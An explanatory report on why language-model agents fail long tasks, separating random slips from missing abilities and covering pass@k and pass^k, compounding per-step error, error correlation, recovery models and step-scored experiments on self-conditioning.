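# Per-step reliability and task capability in AI scaling

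## Two reasons an agent fails a long task

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, a programming terminal or a company's database. The model reads its instructions, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or gives up. Simon Willison writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software that supplies the tools and returns their results to the model is called a harness or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so a change to either can change the score.

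Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. An agent may fail because some part of the task is beyond its ability, or because it makes a mistake on a part it can usually do. The two kinds of failure can look alike in a single attempt, but they call for different remedies and may become less common at different rates as developers build larger and better-trained models. Predicting when an agent can work for days without supervision therefore requires knowing which kind is more common.

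### Tasks, steps and slips

A task is a single job with fixed inputs and a rule for deciding whether the agent has succeeded. Each attempt at it is a trial. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. In one, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's agent to change the flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the airline's database matches the one correct final state and the agent gave the customer the necessary information, with no partial credit.

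A step is a unit of work in a task that can be right or wrong on its own, such as looking up the class of the ticket or finding the rule that applies to it. Per-step accuracy is the probability that the agent gets a step right, given that it got the earlier ones right. Testers have some choice in how finely they divide a task into steps, so a per-step accuracy figure means little without the step size.

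An agent might fail the basic economy task because it can't connect the wording of the policy with the ticket, in which case it will go wrong at the same place every time the airline runs it. Or it might apply the rule correctly in nine conversations and miss it in the tenth. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same request takes a somewhat different path each time, and some of those paths contain a mistake.

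The agent that never applies the rule lacks a capability. Task capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, as shown by at least some successes in repeated attempts. The agent that misses the rule in one conversation out of ten has the capability but lacks reliability, which is how consistently an agent succeeds at tasks within its capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of reliability, drawn from aviation and nuclear engineering. It has four parts: consistency, robustness under changed conditions, the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and limits on the harm a failure does. Of these, consistency bears most directly on long tasks. The paper also stresses that a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits while a very capable one is erratic.

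An agent can slip while planning as well as while executing, and it may lack an ability that execution requires even when somebody hands it the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Their example is again a flight booking. The plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. Execution means looking up each item and combining it with what the agent has already found. They argue that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. They may well be right, but knowing that an agent failed in execution isn't enough to tell whether it slipped or lacked an ability. To find that out, one has to run the task again.

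### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents take a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have an average success rate of 50%. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, accuracy alone cannot show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or fails at random at the same rate. Now suppose both agents attempt every task eight times, and each attempt is independent.

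| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tasks it solves all eight times | 50% | 0.4% |
| Share of tasks it solves at least once | 50% | 99.6% |

Agent B's chance of succeeding eight times in a row is (1/2)^8, which is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. It is equally likely to fail all eight times, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 99.6%. Agent A's figures do not change with repeated attempts, because it does the same thing every time.

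The last two rows of the table show pass@k ("pass at k"), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. Researchers who test code-writing models already used pass@k, since one working program among k attempts is enough if automatic tests can identify it. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where an airline wants the right outcome in every conversation. The two measures are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, and the gap between them shows how much of an agent's failure varies from one attempt to the next.

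Testers usually run each task n times, with n larger than k, and estimate both measures from the number of successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

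An agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials on a task has an estimated pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%, and an estimated pass@2 of 44/45, or 98%. The tester calculates these estimates for each task before averaging over tasks. Agent A solves half the tasks every time, so its pass^8 is 50%. Raising its average success rate of 50% to the eighth power would instead give 0.4%, which is the figure for agent B.

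Rabanser and colleagues measure the same property with a single number. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0. An agent that failed all 100 tasks on every attempt would also score 1, so the number is only informative alongside the success rate.

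Real agents are mixtures of A and B, and it is hard to tell a missing ability from a rare success. An agent that solves a task once in a hundred attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred, so whether it counts as capable depends on how many attempts the tester runs. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent. For example, the grading program may look for a file in a location that the instructions never mention.

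### Why the difference matters for forecasts

A company that needs a 99% success rate can give agent A its 50 tasks today, provided somebody knows which 50 they are. It can't give agent B any tasks without a way to check the results. If a check can recognise correct work, agent B becomes the more useful of the two, because the company can let it try each task up to eight times and get nearly every task done, while retries don't help agent A.

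The same difference affects what to expect on longer tasks. If an agent can do every step of a long task and fails only because it occasionally slips, then halving the rate of slips roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues build their case on this point, arguing that gains in accuracy on short tasks that look small and shrinking can still greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. If the agent fails because it can't do one step out of a hundred, greater accuracy on the other ninety-nine won't let it finish the task. A later model may well acquire the missing ability, but the trend in accuracy on steps that agents can already do would be a poor way to predict when.

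Long tasks also make the two reasons harder to tell apart. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot repair a mistake, will complete a 100-step task in about 0.6% of attempts. It will most likely fail all of its first eight attempts. Judged by completed tasks, it looks as incapable as agent A does on the tasks it fails, even though it can do every step. Repeated runs can distinguish the two reasons on tasks of moderate length, but on very long tasks someone has to score the individual steps.

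### Where the question came from

The worry about slips predates most of today's agents and began with language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* in March 2023, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, argued that such models are "doomed". His lecture slides from that July, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), give the reasoning. If every token has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this. The argument applies even if no token is too hard for the model, but it assumes that errors are independent and cannot be repaired.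 *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) singles out these two assumptions for testing.

Two years later, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made a related observation about agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR proposed rating agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It thought this made sense because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. METR offered this as an impression that made its approach plausible, but it is also a testable claim about which kind of failure is more common.

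### Hazard rates and success curves

METR plots the probability that an agent completes a task against the task's length, measured as the time a human expert needs. This success curve falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which it crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, to explain why an agent might manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even though the longer task might seem to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one 8-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, if the second is no harder or easier than the first. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment or step, given no failure so far. With a constant hazard rate, an agent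 is like a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted. A rising hazard rate would mean that the agent becomes more error-prone as the work goes on, and a falling one would mean that it is less likely to fail once it has got through the early part. Time here is measured by how long the work would take a human expert, however quickly the agent does it.

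Missing abilities can make an agent's success curve fall with task length, just as random slips can. Suppose each task consists of 20 different steps. One agent slips at random on 5% of steps. Another never slips but can't do 5% of the kinds of step that turn up in such tasks. Both complete about 36% of the tasks, and their success rates would also match on longer or shorter tasks. But if they attempted each task eight times, the first agent would solve 97% of the tasks at least once and almost none every time, while the second would solve the same 36% every time.

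Inferring a hazard rate from a success curve also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption. It is needed because the points on the curve come from different tasks, each with a single length, and nobody observes how an agent would have done on the first half hour of a four-hour task if that half hour had been the whole task. The assumption could fail if, for example, a longer list of instructions distracts the agent from the first item.

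The underlying question, which evidence can help answer, is therefore whether slips become rarer with model scale and time as quickly as missing abilities do. It raises several narrower questions. When researchers make sure that an agent can do every step of a task, does its accuracy fall as they add more steps, and does it fall less for larger models? How much can they learn from a success curve about what happens inside a task, and what more can they learn from repeated runs? Have newer agents become more consistent as fast as their average scores have risen? Can checking and retrying remove slips at a tolerable cost?

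## How small errors compound over many steps

Suppose an agent can do every step of a task and fails only when it slips. Its chance of finishing then depends on its per-step accuracy and on the number of steps. If it gets the first step right with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ given that the first was right, and so on, its chance of getting all n steps right is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This holds whatever causes the slips. If every step has the same accuracy p, the product becomes

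P(all n steps right) = p^n

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step completes 10 steps without a mistake in 90% of attempts, 100 steps in 37%, and 500 steps in less than 1%.

### Horizon length

To find the horizon length, the number of steps an agent can complete in a row with a chosen probability s of making no error, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives the result for four accuracies and three success rates, to the nearest whole step.

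| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a chart of step accuracy, but it increases the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138.

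Sinha and colleagues invert the formula to find the step accuracy an agent would need for its 50% horizon to double at regular intervals. Starting from a horizon of one step, the accuracy needed after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t), which gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. Each gain soon shrinks to about half the previous one, while the horizon keeps doubling. Scores on a single-step benchmark can therefore look close to the maximum while task length is growing fast. Such a benchmark also becomes poor at distinguishing between agents. On a test of 1,000 steps, an agent with 99.9% accuracy will make one error on average and an agent with 99.95% will make half an error, so a few wrongly marked answers would hide the difference.

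The compounding formula does not specify how fast error rates fall as training uses more computing power, so it leaves open whether high reliability is practical. If the error rate fell in inverse proportion to the square root of computing power, halving it would take four times as much; if it fell in inverse proportion to the tenth root, halving it would take about a thousand times as much. Coveney and Succi (2025) argue in *The wall confronting large language models* that the scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to its size, data and computing power, make it intractable to raise reliability to the standards of scientific work.

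### Smooth gains and sudden abilities

The same arithmetic had already appeared in a debate about "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that large language models have and small ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring method. Suppose four successively larger models get each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%. If an answer counts only when all five digits are right, the models score 3%, 17%, 59% and 90%, which looks as if an ability has suddenly appeared. But the average number of wrong digits falls without a jump, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

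"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The jumps disappeared when the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With all-or-nothing scoring but far more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, much as p^n predicts for n tokens that are each correct with probability p. The paper also found that two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

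In this report's terms, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that models appeared to lack some abilities because they had high slip rates on multi-step answers. Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models improve only once their training loss drops below a threshold, whether scoring is continuous or all-or-nothing. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that continuous scores don't make multiple-choice results predictable, because those results also depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers listed.

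The clearest counterexample is a sudden jump in accuracy on a single token, where errors cannot compound. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten models at each size started from different random points. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the correct next token stayed close to zero and then jumped within a short stretch of training. The timing of the jump varied with the starting point. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also reports abrupt switches in behaviour under continuous scores, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of score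 explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. So the accuracy of a step need not rise smoothly, and a forecast that extends a smooth trend in p assumes that the model has already learned the step.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument against language models uses the same formula, with tokens as the steps and p = 1 − e, where e is the chance of an error on each token. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the argument again in September 2025.

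The conclusion follows for any fixed e, but training can make e smaller. LeCun acknowledged this in 2023, in tweets reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, though he thought training couldn't eliminate the problem. Nobody needs answers of unlimited length, and for any given length, a small enough e makes success as close to certain as one likes. Whether the models are "doomed" therefore depends on how small e can get. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that there is a floor, because on some tasks the context doesn't contain enough information to determine the right output. That would limit any system given the same context, however it produced its answer.

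Other replies challenge the assumptions. Two of these are that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, by Brando Miranda, a co-author of the 2023 paper on emergence, identifies a third, that every token carries the same risk of error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

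### Unequal steps

For a given average error rate, an answer is most likely to be free of errors when the risk is spread evenly across its tokens. If each of 100 tokens carries a 1% risk of error, the answer is correct 36.6% of the time. If ten tokens carry a 10% risk each and the other ninety carry none, it is correct 34.9% of the time. Concentrating the risk helps long answers only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text.

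Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that it does. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, and a majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct text is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups, and e_non approaches zero as the context builds up. Everything then depends on how k grows. Suppose that key tokens have a 5% error rate, that the rest have none, and that a text of 100 tokens contains ten key ones. It comes out right 60% of the time. Now lengthen it to 10,000 tokens. If k stays at a tenth of the text, there are 1,000 key tokens and the chance of success is practically nil. If k grows as the square root of the length, there are 100 and the chance is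 0.6%. If k grows as the logarithm there are 20 and the chance is 36%, and if the text needs no further key decisions it remains 60%.

There is little evidence that k grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but a constant 9% means that k grows in proportion to n, so the decline is still exponential, only with a smaller exponent. Better support comes from systems that compress the context by 99% and lose less than 1.5% in accuracy, which would be hard to explain if every part of a text stayed important. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted their curves to data. The slow-growth hypothesis seems less plausible for agents than for prose, because an essay's main facts may be settled early, while each additional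 file or customer an agent handles tends to require new decisions.

### Errors that come together

For the same per-step accuracy, an agent is usually more likely to complete a run without mistakes if its errors are correlated than if they are independent. If an agent has 90% accuracy on each of two steps, it gets both right 81% of the time when errors are independent. When the errors always coincide, it gets both right 90% of the time, because the same 10% of runs contain all the mistakes. In general, the chance of getting both steps right is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on each step and ρ is the correlation between the two steps, so any positive correlation raises it.

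The same happens over many steps when errors have a common cause that makes some runs good and others bad. Suppose that half of an agent's runs contain no errors at all and that in the other half it errs on 2% of steps. Its average step accuracy is 99%, and p^n predicts that it will complete 100 steps in 37% of attempts. It actually completes them in 57%. At 1,000 steps the prediction is 0.004% and the true figure 50%. (With three or more steps, correlation between pairs is not quite enough to guarantee an improvement, but a common cause of this kind is.)

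Average step accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to performance on long runs. For 100 steps at 99% each, the chance of a flawless run could be anything from zero, if every run contains exactly one mistake, to 99%, if all the mistakes fall in the same 1% of runs. The product of accuracies at the start of this section still holds, because each term is the accuracy given that all earlier steps were right. When there are good and bad runs, that conditional accuracy rises with each step as the bad runs drop out. A tester who averages over all steps, including those that follow a mistake, will underestimate how often the agent finishes without a mistake.

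Performance suffers when the hazard rate, the chance of an error at each step, rises after a mistake. The extra mistakes bring no offsetting increase in flawless runs, because a run stops being flawless at its first mistake. They matter most in tasks where the agent could otherwise have recovered. Sinha and colleagues found an effect of this kind, called self-conditioning, when they scored models step by step.

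### Recovering from a mistake

LeCun's formula assumes that an answer cannot recover from its first error. In many tasks, errors can be corrected. For example, a coding agent can run the tests, see a failure and fix the bug. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that even in plain text, a token that takes a model away from its training data need not lead to incoherent or false sentences.

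Miranda proposes a simple rival to p^n with two states, on track and off track. At each step an agent that is on track leaves it with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability f. The chance of being on track after n steps is

f/(e + f) + e/(e + f) × (1 − e − f)^n

With f = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With any recovery, the chance of being on track levels off at f/(e + f) instead of falling to zero. For e = 1% and f = 10%, the chance is 91% after either 100 or 1,000 steps. If the agent's own mistakes confuse it so much that f is only 0.1%, the chance is 39% after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. Miranda wants to find out whether this model or p^n better fits systems that work with a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, but gives no results in the post. The model leaves out irreversible mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account.

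Researchers who train machines to imitate experts had studied this problem long before. In behaviour cloning, a system learns from recordings to copy what an expert did in each situation. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the copy departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its total loss over n steps can be of the order of εn² rather than εn (recounted in Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). One mistake can put the system in a situation the recordings never covered, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The n² arises because the first mistake can happen at any of n steps and can add loss at up to n steps. A method called DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, lets the system act and has the expert say what it should have done in the situations it reached. If the expert could recover from any single wrong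 action with little added loss, the system's total loss then grows only in proportion to n.

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can be avoided even without an expert on call. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models are also trained on, and bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than adding up errors step by step. The number of recordings needed for a given level of performance does not grow with the length of the task if the total reward is fixed, and grows in proportion to the length if the task gives a reward at every step. Longer recordings contain more examples to learn from, so the error rate at each step can fall as tasks get longer. If the chance of any departure stays the same while runs get longer, the average chance of a first departure at each step must be falling, so e is not the same for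 short and long tasks.

These results require that the learner be able to represent the expert exactly, that it use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation. People who write text don't meet the last condition. When experts vary and every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed may again grow with the square of the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. Results for language generation were largely similar but less clear-cut.

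### Noise that builds up

On some tasks, accuracy holds up well and then falls much faster than p^n predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern on simple repetitive tasks. The drop typically comes between 10 and 300 steps, far too early to be caused by the models running out of context. The study reproduces the drop with a statistical model in which an error at any position can affect every other position. Without these interactions, the statistical model reduces to p^n.

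*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token when predicting the next. Only a few digits matter at each step of adding two long numbers, but Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the model also gives a little attention to the irrelevant ones, and that the resulting errors add up across the context. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold, because below it the correct token is still the closest match.

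They assume that the largest such error in a run has q independent components, each following a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The accuracy is then the probability that the error stays under the threshold:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version, which together give the share of a bell-curve error that lies within a given distance of zero. The two adjustable numbers have an interpretation. The noise rate r is the average squared error at c = 1, as a fraction of the squared threshold, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Because r is a squared quantity, halving it multiplies the horizon by only about 1.4. Halving the size of the errors themselves doubles the horizon, as in the simple formula.

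One of their tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, and they told the model exactly how to work out each move. Their fitted values for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put its 50% point at about 130 moves. The table compares the fitted curve with the curve for a constant error rate that has the same 50% point.

| Number of moves | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Constant error rate |
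|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 60 | 99% | 73% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |

On a task like this, a tester could infer almost nothing about performance at 130 moves from near-perfect results at 30. Errors within a run are also correlated, because the same faulty attention affects the model throughout. If error rates were fixed, this correlation would make performance decline more gradually. The decline is steeper because the noise grows as the task gets longer.

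Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, addition and multiplication, using about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They report that p^n fits the data poorly, while their formula fits well in nearly every case but fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that Pro switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers, and the formula fitted again when they prescribed a method. They also changed the multiplication prompt to label each digit with its place. By their fitted values, Flash's accuracy then fell to 50% at 17 digits instead of about 8, compared with 12 digits for the stronger Pro with the ordinary prompt.

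The good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the mechanism. The formula fits equally well on average if the width of the error grows with the square root of the length, as it would if the separate errors were unrelated, instead of with the length itself. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the version above because its values of q are easier to interpret. They make a good case that the failures are not the "collapse of reasoning" that Shojaee and colleagues suggested in 2025 for the Tower of Hanoi, since accuracy collapsed in the same way when the prompt supplied the whole algorithm.

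These failures may not be slips in the sense of varying from one attempt to the next. In Raju and Netrapalli's model, the error depends on the input and not on chance, so a language model that gets a particular long sum wrong should get it wrong again. Even though it can do every step, it would fail the same tasks on every run, like agent A. Their data can't show whether this happens, because they used a different input for each prompt.

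## Experiments that score every step

Researchers can tell slips from missing abilities by testing a model on a task that requires only abilities it already has. They choose a step that the model gets right almost every time, give the model the plan and the facts it needs, and then ask for more and more steps. If accuracy falls as the task gets longer, the cause can't be a missing plan or missing knowledge.

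Sinha and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words provide the plan, the dictionary provides the knowledge, and each word counts as one step. The researchers can lengthen the task by adding turns or putting more words in each turn.

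The experiments score a running total in two ways. A run is flawless up to a given turn if every total so far is right. A single turn counts as right if the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that writes 14 instead of 13 and then adds 5 to get 19 has made one mistake, not two. Unlike per-step accuracy, turn accuracy therefore includes turns that follow a mistake.

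When the researchers asked only for the lookup, or only for the sum of two numbers, accuracy stayed close to perfect over long conversations. Accuracy declined slowly when they gave the model each number directly and asked it to keep a running total, and faster when the model also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

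### How much model size helps

Sinha and colleagues first tested two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would need to get 95.5% of steps right to have a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, so Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over those turns was no better than that.

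In both families, larger models sustained the task for more steps, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Each family had at most four sizes, so the researchers sensibly did not fit a scaling law. The result still matters because larger models are usually thought to do better by storing more knowledge, and this task requires none. Some of the errors were not arithmetic mistakes. About a tenth of answers broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did worse because it tried to write its working inside the answer.

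Other experiments find a weaker connection between step accuracy and model size. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four synthetic tasks: keeping account balances, following a variable through reassignments, applying a series of edits to a string, and using a tool to trace a hidden chain. Among the six open models, which ranged from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, the correlation between step accuracy and the logarithm of size was 0.36, so size on that scale accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. A correlation this small would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, whether the calculation used six models or all 24 combinations of model and task. The six models also come from different developers and generations, so the effect of size is mixed with that of training. Comparisons within one model family, like those of Sinha and colleagues,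 are better evidence about size.

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested longer outputs. Models had to transform every record in a long list, for example by adding a few numbers, sorting identifiers or looking up a pair of words. The output is about as long as the input, and a program checks each record. With reasoning switched off, average accuracy across seven open-weight models fell by 62.8% in relative terms as input and output together grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of them, fell from 91% to 55%. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters ended at 44%, only three points above the 35-billion version.

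The records also show that, on the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. They could still sort, but had lost their place in the input.

### A projection that hides differences in ability

Mittal reports a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and uses it to project how often agents would succeed on tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks. The first two columns of figures show that Mittal can't have calculated these projections by raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps.

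| Number of steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to that power | Average over a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 37% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 34% |
| 30 | 30% | 0.00004% | 30% |
| 100 | 24% | practically 0 | 24% |

Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but it most likely raised the accuracy of each combination of model and task to the power separately and then averaged the results. The last column shows what this method gives for an invented group in which 24% of the combinations almost never err, 27% get 95% of steps right and 49% get 23% right. The group's mean accuracy is also 0.61, and its results match every projection to within a percentage point.

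If that is what happened, 0.61 doesn't describe any particular agent. The 24% success rate at 100 steps would mean that about a quarter of the combinations nearly always succeed and the rest nearly always fail. That is much closer to agent A, which solves the same tasks every time, than to an agent that makes mistakes at random. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations, so Mittal's claim that agents "rot geometrically" may hold for many of them, but the projection mostly reflects which models can do which tasks.

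Willette and colleagues' results show a similar split. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 55% of records right in the longest documents, which can contain thousands. It completed 41 of 240 documents without an error, but would have completed none if its errors were spread evenly. Its accuracy was 96% on arithmetic and 26% on rearranging tables, so an overall average describes neither well.

### Self-conditioning

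In Sinha and colleagues' test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The growing text might have been harder for the model to use, or the model's earlier mistakes might have led it to make more, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the text. Any further loss as they add errors is due to self-conditioning.

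Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting level even after a flawless history, and that it kept falling as the share of errors in the history rose. Model size helped only with the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect on turn 100 after a flawless history, but they still got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong totals leads to more wrong totals. The same tendency lets models pick up a task from a few examples, which larger models do better.

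The effect disappeared in the "thinking" models tested. Developers train these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. The training may have made them less inclined to imitate their past answers. It may also have helped that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models didn't refer back to their previous answers when reasoning about a new one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, so written reasoning alone is not enough.

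Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns also helped a lot, but only because the task requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. Taking a majority vote over several answers on each turn barely helped. Voting should remove mistakes that vary between samples, so this suggests that many of the model's mistakes recurred across samples and were less random than the word "slip" implies.

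An agent can also stay wrong without making any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of several hundred records and number each one. In one experiment, Serval altered a single number in the model's history, making it ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. Every later number was wrong, but each was exactly one more than the number before it, so the model would have made no further mistakes under Sinha and colleagues' scoring of turns. When each later message included the last correct number, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

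*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports figures from more realistic work. In software engineering, an agent's step is wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures are 58.1% and 5.3%. Self-conditioning could produce such a gap, but so could a hard stretch of work that causes several mistakes in a row, or a sensible step based on an earlier wrong result. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, counts the last of these separately as cascade errors. Errors specific to long tasks made up between 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6), and cascade errors were the largest category among them.

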